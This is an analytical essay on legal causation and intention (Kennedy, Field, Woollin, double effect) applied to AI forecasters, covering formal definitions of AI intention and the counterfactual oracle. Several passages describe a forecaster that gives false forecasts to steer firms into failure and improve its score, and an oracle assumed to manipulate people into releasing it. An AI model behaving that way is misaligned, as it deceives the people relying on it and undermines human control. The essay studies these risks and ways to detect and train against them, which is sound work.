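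The court found the conviction unsafe for two further reasons. The jury should have decided whether Farquhar's decision was free, deliberate and informed, but the judge's directions had in effect taken that question away from them. The directions had also joined three possible methods of killing (drink, Dalmane and smothering) with "and/or", so the jury could have convicted Field of smothering Farquhar without enough evidence that it had happened.

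The judges added that the prosecution could have presented a much simpler case. If Field had secretly given Farquhar the Dalmane, intending him to drink on top of it and die, Farquhar would not have chosen to take the sedative. His decision to drink would not have been fully informed either, since the hidden sedative would have made the whisky more dangerous.

The court quashed the conviction, ordered a retrial and gave the prosecution leave to appeal. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *R v Field* (2026), the questions on appeal included whether the Supreme Court should reconsider *Kennedy*. The justices heard the case in October 2026 and unanimously dismissed the appeal, in a judgment reported in early December. Scottish Legal News reports that they held that *Kennedy* is still good law, and that a supplier's secret intention to cause death is not enough by itself to make a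 decision to drink or take a drug legally uninformed. Field now faces a retrial.

### Hidden aims and hidden facts

The ruling distinguishes not knowing what another person wants from not knowing what one is doing. The same distinction applies to the ways an AI adviser might mislead the lenders. The two systems described earlier both announce 0.4, one because it is self-consistent and the other because its training favoured failures. The lenders don't know which system they are using. By analogy with *Field*, their decision is still informed, because the figure is correct in both cases and withdrawing has the same consequences.

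A third system announces 0, and the firm's true chance of survival after the announcement is 0.2. Here the lenders are wrong about the fact their decision depends on. They are like someone who drinks whisky without knowing it contains a sedative, and the exception for deception or mistake could apply. It would matter whether the error changed what they did. The lenders withdraw from all 100 firms after a forecast of 0 and from 60 after a forecast of 0.4, so the error accounts for at least 40 of the 100 withdrawals.

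The honest answer of 0.4 can also leave the lenders uninformed about the consequences of their own choice. The firm survives with probability 0.7 if they renew and 0.2 if they withdraw, and 0.4 is the average of the two, weighted by how often lenders renew after that forecast. A lender may instead take 0.4 to be the firm's chance of survival whatever the lenders do, which is the kind of mistake that counted in the swimmer's case. But the adviser has told them nothing false, and neither *Kennedy* nor *Field* settles whether a true but incomplete statement can make a choice uninformed. An adviser could avoid the difficulty by giving a separate forecast for each option, which a later section examines.

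*Field* is also in tension with another pattern Moore lists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Courts often follow the maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it, so intention usually extends legal causation to consequences that would otherwise be too distant. In the whisky case, the victim's own choice ruled out legal causation despite an intention to kill.

### When the earlier act leaves little choice

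Even a fully informed choice can result largely from what someone else did earlier. In 2015 Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen, leaving him terribly injured and paralysed. After more than a year in hospital, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful, and doctors there ended his life. The trial judge ruled that Wallace had no case to answer on murder because van Dongen and his doctors had made their own decisions. In *R v Wallace* (2018), the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, holding that a jury could find that the attack was still a cause of death, and ordered a new trial. The second jury acquitted Wallace of murder and manslaughter but convicted her of the acid attack.

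Van Dongen knew exactly what he was asking for, so the case can't be decided on the ground that he lacked information. He wanted to die because of suffering that Wallace had inflicted. In Moore's terms, she had supplied the motive, whereas Kennedy had supplied only a means to a victim who already wanted the drug.

Several criminal lawyers think *Wallace* was wrong. According to the Court of Appeal, Andrew Simester, a leading critic, argues that both *Wallace* and the 2021 ruling on Field departed from *Kennedy*, a binding precedent. He also argues that respect for a person's free choice limits how far criminal responsibility can spread, and that this limit weakens if courts can find a choice was not really free whenever the defendant behaved badly enough. The court adopted that criticism in relation to Field's conviction. The opposing worry is that a strict rule protects people who drive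 others to their deaths. *Benjamin Field murder conviction quashed*, in Solicitors Journal, notes that the point could matter in homicide prosecutions where someone has died by suicide after prolonged domestic abuse, and three groups, including the Centre for Women's Justice, made submissions to the Supreme Court.

For an AI adviser, the comparison depends on how much choice the forecast leaves its readers. A forecast of 0.4 does not compel a single lender with years of dealings with the firm to withdraw. A depositor who sees a queue outside the bank has less choice, because money left there may be lost. If a forecast starts the run, later depositors still act deliberately and knowingly, but the forecast and the people who reacted first have left them no reasonable alternative. *Wallace* would support tracing the bank's failure back through such choices to the forecast. The analogy is weak,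 though, because Wallace had committed a violent crime and the forecaster may have done nothing wrong.

### Why encouraging and assisting need rules of their own

If a person's free choice means that no one else caused the result, someone who persuades another person to commit murder has not caused the death. Few people would accept a legal system that let the persuader go free, and criminal law avoids this through accessory liability, which makes a person responsible for taking part in someone else's crime. An English statute of 1861 lets courts try and punish a person who helps or encourages an offence in the same way as the person who commits it. The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish defended treating complicity separately from causation in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). He argued that the law needs a doctrine of complicity because it doesn't regard one person's free act as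 caused by another.

The prosecution also has less to prove about causation when it charges someone as an accessory. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court explained that the prosecution must prove encouragement or assistance, but not that it affected what the other person did. The prosecution must also prove a guilty state of mind, including an intention to encourage or assist. An adviser who carelessly gives a burglar useful information is therefore not an accessory to the burglary.

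The main limit is that a person can be an accessory only to a crime. In *Kennedy*, the dead man had committed no crime by injecting himself, so the supplier could not be his accessory. Farquhar's drinking was not a crime either. Parliament has filled part of this gap by creating separate offences. The statute that decriminalised suicide in England and Wales in 1961 made it an offence to encourage or assist one. Under a 2007 statute, encouraging or assisting a crime is also an offence, even if nobody goes on to commit the crime.

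None of these rules would make anyone liable for the AI's forecast in the running example. Lenders commit no crime when they decline to renew a loan, so an adviser cannot be an accessory to one. If the lenders chose freely and with full information, the adviser did not cause the firm's failure either. Even a forecaster who set out to ruin the firm could avoid liability under both doctrines if the forecast was accurate.

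A false forecast might be treated differently. Criminal law has long recognised the "innocent agent", someone who carries out another person's crime without knowing it. If a poisoner gives a nurse a deadly dose labelled as medicine, the poisoner is the killer, because the nurse did not know the dose was deadly. A lender misled by a forecast of 0 is somewhat like the nurse, and so is a lending program that withdraws automatically whenever the forecast falls below 0.5. With the program, there may be no human choice between the answer and the harm, in which case the doctrine of the intervening act would not apply.

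### Negligence: when the later choice is the risk

Civil claims for careless harm work differently. Suppose a hotel leaves its master key on an unattended desk and a thief uses it to rob a guest. The thief's choice was free, deliberate and informed, but the hotel was careless because someone might use the key to steal. It would make little sense to excuse the hotel because of the theft it should have prevented.

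The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, adopted this approach in its *Restatement Third of Torts*. When an independent act is also a factual cause of the harm, Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A court therefore identifies the dangers a careful person would have guarded against and asks whether the harm came from one of them. If it did, a later human choice doesn't prevent liability, even if that choice was criminal.

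English judges have reached similar results. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom officers knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in a police cell. The House of Lords treated him as being of sound mind, so his act would have met the test later used in *Kennedy*. It still did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to protect him against that very act. The Lords halved the damages to reflect his share of responsibility. Criminal law cannot divide responsibility this way, because its verdict must be guilty or not guilty.

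Foreseeability alone does not always make someone liable for what other people choose to do. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main and damaged a house. The house then stood empty, and squatters caused further damage. The Court of Appeal held that the council was not liable for what the squatters did, although the lower court judge had found that squatting was reasonably foreseeable. Under the approach in section 34, the case would depend on whether squatters were among the dangers that made it careless to break a water main. It seems unlikely that they were.

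The answer is usually clearer when a forecaster's customers are lenders. The main danger of a careless forecast is that people will act on it, so the lenders' reaction can hardly break the chain of causation. To win, the firm would still have to show that the forecaster owed it a duty of care, which the later section on liability discusses.

The firm would also have to prove factual causation. Suppose a careful adviser would have announced 0.4 and a careless one announces 0. Of 100 firms, 60 would fail after the careful forecast and 80 after the careless one. If the lower forecast never saves a firm that would otherwise have failed, carelessness accounts for 20 of the 80 failures, so the chance that it ruined any particular one of those firms is one in four. Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. On these figures alone, each firm would therefore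 lose, even though the forecaster had ruined about 20 of them.

### Is the rule about causation at all?

In both *Kennedy* and *Reeves*, a man knowingly did something that killed him, after someone else had made it possible. The courts reached different results because the police in *Reeves* had a duty to prevent the death. That difference is hard to reconcile with the view that free choices really do interrupt causes.

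Early in the twentieth century, American critics concluded from such contrasts that factual causation is the only causal part of the inquiry, and that judges who speak of broken chains are deciding where responsibility should end. Judge William Andrews, dissenting in *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), called the drawing of such a line "practical politics". The *Restatement Third* moves towards this view by discussing these problems under the heading "scope of liability" instead of "proximate cause". In England, Lord Bingham wrote in *Kennedy* itself that causation is not a single concept for courts to apply mechanically, without regard to context, and the prosecution in Field's case relied on that passage.

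In *The Metaphysics of Causal Intervention* (2000), Moore raises a similar doubt on different grounds, asking whether anything in the nature of causation could justify the doctrine. A choice could start a wholly new causal chain only if nothing had caused the choice. But people's choices have causes, including what other people tell them, and a person can be responsible for a choice that has causes. If so, the earlier actor's influence reaches the harm through the choice. In *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability* (2007), he argues that the law doesn't need complicity as a separate basis of responsibility, because what accomplices contribute to a crime can already explain why they are to blame.

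Defenders of Hart and Honoré can reply that the principle was never meant as a claim about physical causation. People draw the same line outside court, as with the stranger who pours petrol on a dying fire, and a legal system that ignored it would treat adults as if whoever last spoke to them controlled their decisions. This is a good reason to hold the lenders responsible for their decision, but a weaker reason to ignore the adviser, because two people can be responsible for the same harm, as the divided damages in *Reeves* show.

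Treating causation as a matter of degree would avoid some of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that courts already do this in places, for example when they divide damages among several defendants according to the strength of each causal connection. In the firm example, when the lenders always heed the AI, announcing the self-consistent answer lowers the firm's chance of survival by 0.1 compared with silence. When they heed it half the time, the announcement lowers it by about 0.03. The all-or-nothing rule in *Kennedy* treats the two advisers alike because the lenders choose freely in both cases, although the first adviser has about three times as much effect on the firm.

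## What separates intending an effect from foreseeing it?

An AI adviser that announces the self-consistent answer, 0.4, may foresee that some lenders will withdraw because of it, harming the firm. An adviser that announces 0 because frightened lenders make the firm's fate easier to predict also foresees harm, but only this second adviser chooses its answer in order to cause it. Moral philosophers have long argued over how much this difference between foreseeing and intending matters, and criminal courts distinguish the two in their own way. More recently, computer scientists have defined intention precisely enough to apply the concept to a machine.

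### The doctrine of double effect

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that they intend to save their own life and use no more force than necessary. Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes four conditions that Joseph Mangan set out in 1949. In plainer words, they are:

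- The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to outweigh it.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing the bombs will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Many people think the first pilot acts wrongly and the second may be justified, even if the deaths are equally certain.

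The fourth condition, proportionality, stops the doctrine from excusing every side effect. A doctor may not give a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones, even if the only aim is to relieve pain. Michael Walzer added in 1977 that people who foresee such harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it.

An adviser that announces 0.4 can meet the first three conditions, because announcing a correct forecast is at least a neutral act and the lenders learn something useful whether or not the firm then fails. Proportionality is harder to meet. About 60 of 100 such firms fail after that announcement and about 50 fail after silence, so a defender would have to show that informing the lenders justifies about ten more failures, and that there is no less harmful way to inform them. The adviser that announces 0 fails the third condition, because it gets its better score through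 the failures.

### How criminal law treats near-certain side effects

In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or cause really serious injury. If intention covered only what a killer aimed at, a man who blew up an airliner to collect insurance money could say he never intended the passengers to die. Lawyers call a result like this obliquely intended, meaning that the person did not aim at it but foresaw it as virtually certain.

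The defendant in *R v Woollin* (1998) lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Under its ruling, when a defendant did not aim at the result, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised it.

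Before *Woollin*, courts had accepted foresight of less than virtual certainty. In *Hyam*, in the 1970s, the Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down a rival's house and killed the rival's children. The three judges in the majority gave three different accounts of how likely the harm had to seem. Lord Steyn acknowledged that under the stricter test in *Woollin*, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction because the death was never virtually certain. A court can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

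It is less clear whether foresight of this kind is intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", but the direction he approved states only when jurors are entitled to find intention. According to the commentary *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, an earlier case, *Moloney*, treated foresight as only evidence of intention, except where the defendant foresaw the result as a "moral certainty". In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated the *Woollin* test as a rule of evidence, but thought the two readings differed very little in practice.

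The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, distinguishes intending a result from foreseeing it. A person acts "purposely" if causing the result is their conscious object, and "knowingly" if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.

The distinction between intending and foreseeing could soon matter more in England. In its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed splitting murder into two offences, killing with intent to kill and killing with intent to cause serious injury. Only the first would carry a mandatory life sentence. If foreseeing a result as virtually certain counts as intending it for both offences, the sentence could depend on whether the defendant foresaw death or serious injury. Rozenberg, in *Murder, she wrote*, says final recommendations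 are expected in 2028.

*Woollin* and double effect classify the same facts differently. A follower of double effect can agree that the airline bomber did not intend the deaths and still condemn him, because insurance money does not justify killing. English law also condemns him, but by counting the deaths as intended. Counting foreseen harms as intended causes problems when the harm seems justified. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, discusses the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith's example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but that the fire would kill. Smith concluded that a person whose purpose is to prevent a result should not count as obliquely intending it.

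An adviser that announces 0.4 does not obliquely intend the firm's failure, since a 0.6 chance of failure is far from virtual certainty. The answer is less obvious if the adviser announces the same figure for 100 such firms. Each firm then has at least a 0.1 chance of failing because of the forecast. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one firm fails because of its forecast is above 99.99%. Ashton similarly observes of recklessness that small risks add up when an automated system takes them repeatedly. *Woollin* concerned one act and one child, and it gives no rule for a harm that is near-certain in total but unlikely for each possible victim.

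### How close must the harm be to the plan?

Double effect depends on identifying what belongs to a person's means. In 1981 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead until the war is over, but does not strictly need them to die. His plan would work just as well if they could come back to life afterwards. So he could call their deaths a regrettable side effect of making them seem dead, and almost any killer could make a similar excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of closeness and reports that nobody has clearly solved it.

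One could make the same excuse for the adviser that announces 0. Suppose the staff lose their jobs whenever the firm fails. The adviser's score depends on whether the firm survives, not on what happens to the staff, so the job losses look like a side effect even though they always follow from the firm's failure.

Counting every certain consequence as intended, as *Woollin* comes close to doing, would erase the distinction between the two pilots that the doctrine was meant to explain, because the tactical bomber is also certain that civilians will die.

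Warren Quinn proposed a different repair in 1989. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether the harm comes from that involvement. The terror bomber does this even if he doesn't strictly need the deaths, while the tactical bomber does not, since his plan would go better if no civilians lived near the target. Quinn called the terror bomber's kind of agency direct and held that it needs a stronger justification than the tactical bomber's, though he did not claim it is always wrong.

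Quinn's test applies to the adviser that announces 0, because that adviser uses the firm's failure to improve its own score. It arguably applies to the honest adviser too, because that adviser deliberately makes the firm the subject of a public forecast to inform the lenders, and being the subject of the forecast harms the firm. The same would be true of any forecaster whose forecast harms its subject. The test may therefore suit cases of bombing better than cases of advice.

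### Does intention bear on the act or on the agent?

A deeper objection is that even if people can tell intended from foreseen harm, the difference does not affect what they may do. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be strange to reply that the answer depends on which of the two he would be aiming to destroy. He needs to know what the bombs will hit and whether the military gain could justify it, and he cannot learn either by examining his own intentions.

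T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), explained why the doctrine nevertheless seems right. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone else decided. The terror bomber treats the deaths of civilians as a reason in favour of the raid, which is a serious fault in his reasoning. But on Scanlon's view, the raid is wrong because demoralising the enemy does not justify killing civilians, not because of that fault. It would be equally wrong if a confused pilot carried it out for some other reason.

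One reply from defenders of double effect is that an intention is a plan, and that the pilot can ask which plan he may adopt without examining his feelings. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, observed that the two pilots' plans lead to different conduct. If the civilians leave town before the raid, the terror bomber has to find them or choose another target, while the tactical bomber carries on as before. Delaney, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, accepts that judging someone's character is different from judging their action, but holds that intention matters to judging the action. On this view, the terror bomber does something impermissible however much he regrets the deaths.

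The law also makes some outward acts lawful or unlawful depending on their purpose. Ashton's example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. An identical order is lawful if the trader means to honour it. Scanlon could answer that the trader's intention matters here because it determines what will happen next and whether the order misleads anyone.

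For a single forecast, Thomson and Scanlon have the stronger argument. If 0.4 is correct and the lenders have good reason to know it, the fact that the system was trained to favour failures does not make it wrong to publish the forecast. But a developer decides whether to release a whole system, which will answer many questions that nobody has asked yet. The system's reasons for one answer then matter a great deal, because they help the developer predict its other answers. The distinction between intending and foreseeing an effect is therefore useful to the developer even if it has no bearing on whether any single announcement is permissible.

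People may not apply the distinction between intending and foreseeing reliably. Joshua Knobe found that people are more willing to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley towards a worker. A reader may say that the person intended the worker's death if the purpose was to save a rare wildflower, but only foresaw it if the purpose was to save five people. If disapproval affects whether people call a result intended, calling it intended can't independently support their disapproval.

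### Defining intention for a machine

Courts have so far tended to look for the intention of a person behind the machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so the court asked what its programmer had known and intended when writing it. This is harder to apply to a system that learned its behaviour in training. Formal definitions instead base intention on how the system's choice depends on what the choice would bring about. An AI can intend something in this sense without having feelings or wishes.

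Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, represent the world as variables linked by equations. An agent has beliefs about those equations and assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number measuring how good it is. The agent intended to affect a set of variables if fixing them at the values its action would give them would make some alternative at least as good for the agent as that action, and fixing only some of them would not.

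In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, he would have no reason to plant the bomb if that death were already guaranteed. Sibella's death makes no difference to his choice, so he intends to kill only Rufus. If he gains equally from each death, he would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

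A second step identifies the value of the variable that the agent intends, which is the best one it considers possible. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but intends to cure the patient, not to kill them.

Whether an effect counts as intended depends on which alternatives the definition compares with the chosen action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these alternatives the reference set. Suppose someone can save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, and chooses to save George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the person counts as intending to save George. Adding the option of saving Tom and Jim shows that the person also intended to protect the shoes.

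The mathematics makes the problem of closeness precise, as a choice of variables, but doesn't resolve it. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the person and another for the person dying, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable when the bystander cannot imagine the collision without the death.

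They define blameworthiness separately, so an agent can deserve blame for a harm it merely foresaw. The degree of blame is the largest amount by which another action would have lowered the probability of the harm, reduced if that action would have had drawbacks of its own. Announcing 1 would have cut the firm's chance of failure to 0.3. That chance is 0.8 after announcing 0 and 0.6 after announcing 0.4, so the blame before any reduction is 0.5 for announcing 0 and 0.3 for announcing 0.4. The blame for announcing 0.4 shrinks if dishonesty counts as a drawback, because only a false forecast could have saved more firms.

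### A definition taken from law

Drawing on legal sources, Ashton argues that an algorithm can have intentions only if it can choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, and prefer some states of the world to others. Ashton also argues that a definition of intention should depend on what the algorithm itself foresaw. The definition should not require an intended result to be likely, because an assassin could then escape liability by taking a shot that would probably miss. An algorithm that intends an end should also count as intending the steps necessary to reach it, and the definition should allow it to obliquely intend side effects.

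Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect only if the side effect is almost certain given either the action or the result the agent directly intends. The second alternative covers an airline bomber whose bomb rarely works. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes as he intends. It also covers the firm example, where an adviser that intends the firm to fail obliquely intends the staff's job losses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach treats those losses as unintended.

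Ashton's definition of direct intent causes more difficulty for forecasters. It requires a free choice, a result the agent can observe or infer, foreseeable causation, and an aim, which can be implicit. An implicit aim exists whenever some other available action was foreseeably less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this clause by saying it reflects how courts treat someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. But an adviser that announces 0.4 could have made failure less likely by announcing 0.6, so under this definition it directly intends the firm to fail. It could also have made survival less likely by announcing 0.2, so it directly intends the firm to survive too. Nearly every forecast that affects its outcome would count as intended to push the outcome both ways, so the clause cannot separate steering from honest forecasting.

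### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and correct a fault in their second step. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns a reward when a user watches its videos, and the highest reward when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. But because that is the best outcome, the older definition implies that the algorithm intends it and does not intend the viewing its recommendations actually cause.

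The new definition therefore asks about outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes every chance factor in the model. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its action, and let U be its total utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in setting e if three conditions hold:

- O belongs to some set of variables Y. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and e is among those for O. Call these sets of settings, taken together, W.
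- For some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, expected U under π ≤ expected U under π̂ when the variables in Y are held, in the settings W, at the values π would give them.
- No smaller choice of Y or of the settings in W satisfies that inequality.

An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they would grow just as well anyway. The third condition excludes side effects, because guaranteeing them does nothing to remove the agent's reason for acting.

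Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Actual causation refines the test of whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but not if we hold fixed that Billy doesn't throw, so her throw is an actual cause. The proof implies that an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence. For example, if a forecaster wrongly believed that nobody was reading its answers, those answers could ruin a firm without the forecaster intending it.

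The definition is also connected to an earlier idea, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if its utility would change were the variable to respond as though the agent had acted differently, while everything else followed from its actual action. Ward and colleagues show that intention and this incentive both require the causal graph to contain a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the variable, to its utility. Such a path makes both possible, but the graph alone doesn't establish that the agent has the intention.

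### Applying the definition to the two forecasters

We can apply the definition to 100 equally likely settings, pictured as 100 firms. Twenty survive whatever the lenders do, 30 fail whatever they do, and 50 survive only if the lenders renew. After a report of 0, every lender withdraws and only the first 20 survive.

Suppose first that the forecaster minimises its expected Brier loss and correctly predicts how the lenders will react. The table compares its loss in the normal case with its loss in a case where the same 20 firms survive whatever it announces.

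| Forecast announced | Loss if lenders react | Loss if survival is held at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With survival held at 0.2, a report of 0.2 has a lower loss (0.16) than a report of 0 (0.20), so the inequality is satisfied. The forecaster reported 0 for the sake of its effect on survival.

The third condition shows which failures the forecaster intends. Ten of the 100 firms fail after a report of 0 but would have survived after a report of 0.2. Holding the other 90 fixed changes nothing, because they fare the same either way. Holding any four of the ten fixed makes 0.2 at least as good a report as 0, but holding only three fixed does not. Each of the ten belongs to some such group of four, so the forecaster intends all ten failures. It does not intend the failures of the 30 firms that were bound to fail.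 The same calculation for the lenders' decisions shows that it also intends the withdrawals that ruin those ten firms. It does not intend the job losses, because they have no effect on its score.

The reference set matters here too. If the only alternative is the honest report of 0.4, the two losses tie at 0.20 once survival is held fixed, and a tie is enough under the definition. All 20 extra failures are needed to produce the tie, so all 20 are intended. But if the only alternative is 0.5, the figure the forecaster would reach in private, nothing counts as intended. A report of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens to the firm, so holding survival fixed cannot lower it. Anyone applying the definition should therefore compare the report with the full range of possible forecasts.

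Now take a forecaster that reports 0.4 because it believes this will be the firm's chance of survival after the announcement. The Brier loss would favour a report of 0, so suppose instead that the forecaster's utility depends only on the squared difference between its report and the chance of survival. This error is zero when it reports 0.4. If the chance of survival is held at 0.4, every other report has some error (0.04 for a report of 0.2), so none becomes as good as 0.4 and the inequality fails. This forecaster models the lenders' reaction and predicts that 60 of the 100 firms will fail, but it does not intend any of the failures.

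Both forecasters nevertheless have an instrumental control incentive over survival. If the firms fared as they would after a forecast of 1, their chance of survival would be 0.7. The first forecaster, still reporting 0, would have a loss of 0.70 instead of 0.20. The second, still reporting 0.4, would have an error of 0.09 instead of zero. Checking only for incentives of this kind would therefore not distinguish the two forecasters.

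### Tests on real systems

Developers can seldom read a system's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Instead of checking the inequality, developers hold an outcome fixed and see whether the system changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system makes the best choice under every such intervention and changes policy only when it gains from the change.

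They first apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was beside it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

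They then tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to make the user seek medical help. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

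In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the mention of C-4 may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

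These demonstrations used a handful of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged whether an answer had meaningfully changed. Another weakness, which the C-4 case shows, is that a sentence guaranteeing an outcome can give the model new information, and that information may be what changes the answer. This may also explain the aspirin result, since aspirin may be better advice for someone who already has an ambulance coming.

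### What an observer would need to know

To test the firm's forecaster by its behaviour, an observer would hold the chance of survival at the level its original report produced, tell the forecaster so, and ask for a new report. The table also includes a forecaster that ignores its own influence.

| Forecaster | First report | Resulting chance of survival | Report once survival is held there |
|---|---|---|---|
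| Minimises Brier loss, counting its effect on lenders | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Announces the self-consistent answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ignores its own influence | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first forecaster changes its report and the second does not, as the exact definition implies. The third also changes its report, although it intended nothing. It had been wrong about the firm's chances, and the observer corrected it. To interpret a change, the observer has to know whether the forecaster's own model includes the lenders' reaction.

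The observer also needs the reaction function to know at what level to hold survival. If the observer told the forecaster that the lenders had all withdrawn, the honest forecaster would correctly lower its report from 0.4 to 0.2 and wrongly look as though it had been steering. With several outcomes, the observer would in principle have to test every combination of them, which Ward and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice.

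Finally, the forecaster must believe what the observer tells it. If the first forecaster thought the lenders would still read its answer, it would keep reporting 0, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it had never intended to affect them.

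## Can an AI be trained to disregard the effects of its own answers?

It is hard to test a trained forecaster for steering, so designers have looked for ways to train an AI adviser without ever rewarding steering. One approach scores the AI only on answers that nobody reads. A newer approach lets the AI predict the effects of its answers but keeps those effects out of its training.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

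In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that their Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping human control would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it. Switching it off before anyone read its answers would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also its reason to give useful answers.

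They therefore proposed the counterfactual oracle, an AI scored only on what happens when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. A user asks a question that a machine will later be able to check, such as whether a firm will survive the year.
2. The Oracle gives its answer.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does only rarely.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
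5. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The Oracle earns a score only on erased rounds, when nobody sees its answer and so the answer can't affect the outcome. When people do read the answer, the Oracle gets no reward for anything that follows, whether that is a failed firm or its own release. It therefore never has both a motive to influence events and the means to do so.

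The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 on erased rounds and 0 on others. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads o. Suppose the device erases 1% of forecasts about firms like the one in the running example. On those rounds the firm survives with probability 0.5, whatever the AI reported. Averaged over all rounds, the expected Brier loss is 0.0025 for a report of 0.5, 0.0026 for 0.4 and 0.005 for 0. The report of 0 scored best when the lenders' reaction counted, but its loss is now twice that of the honest report of 0.5.

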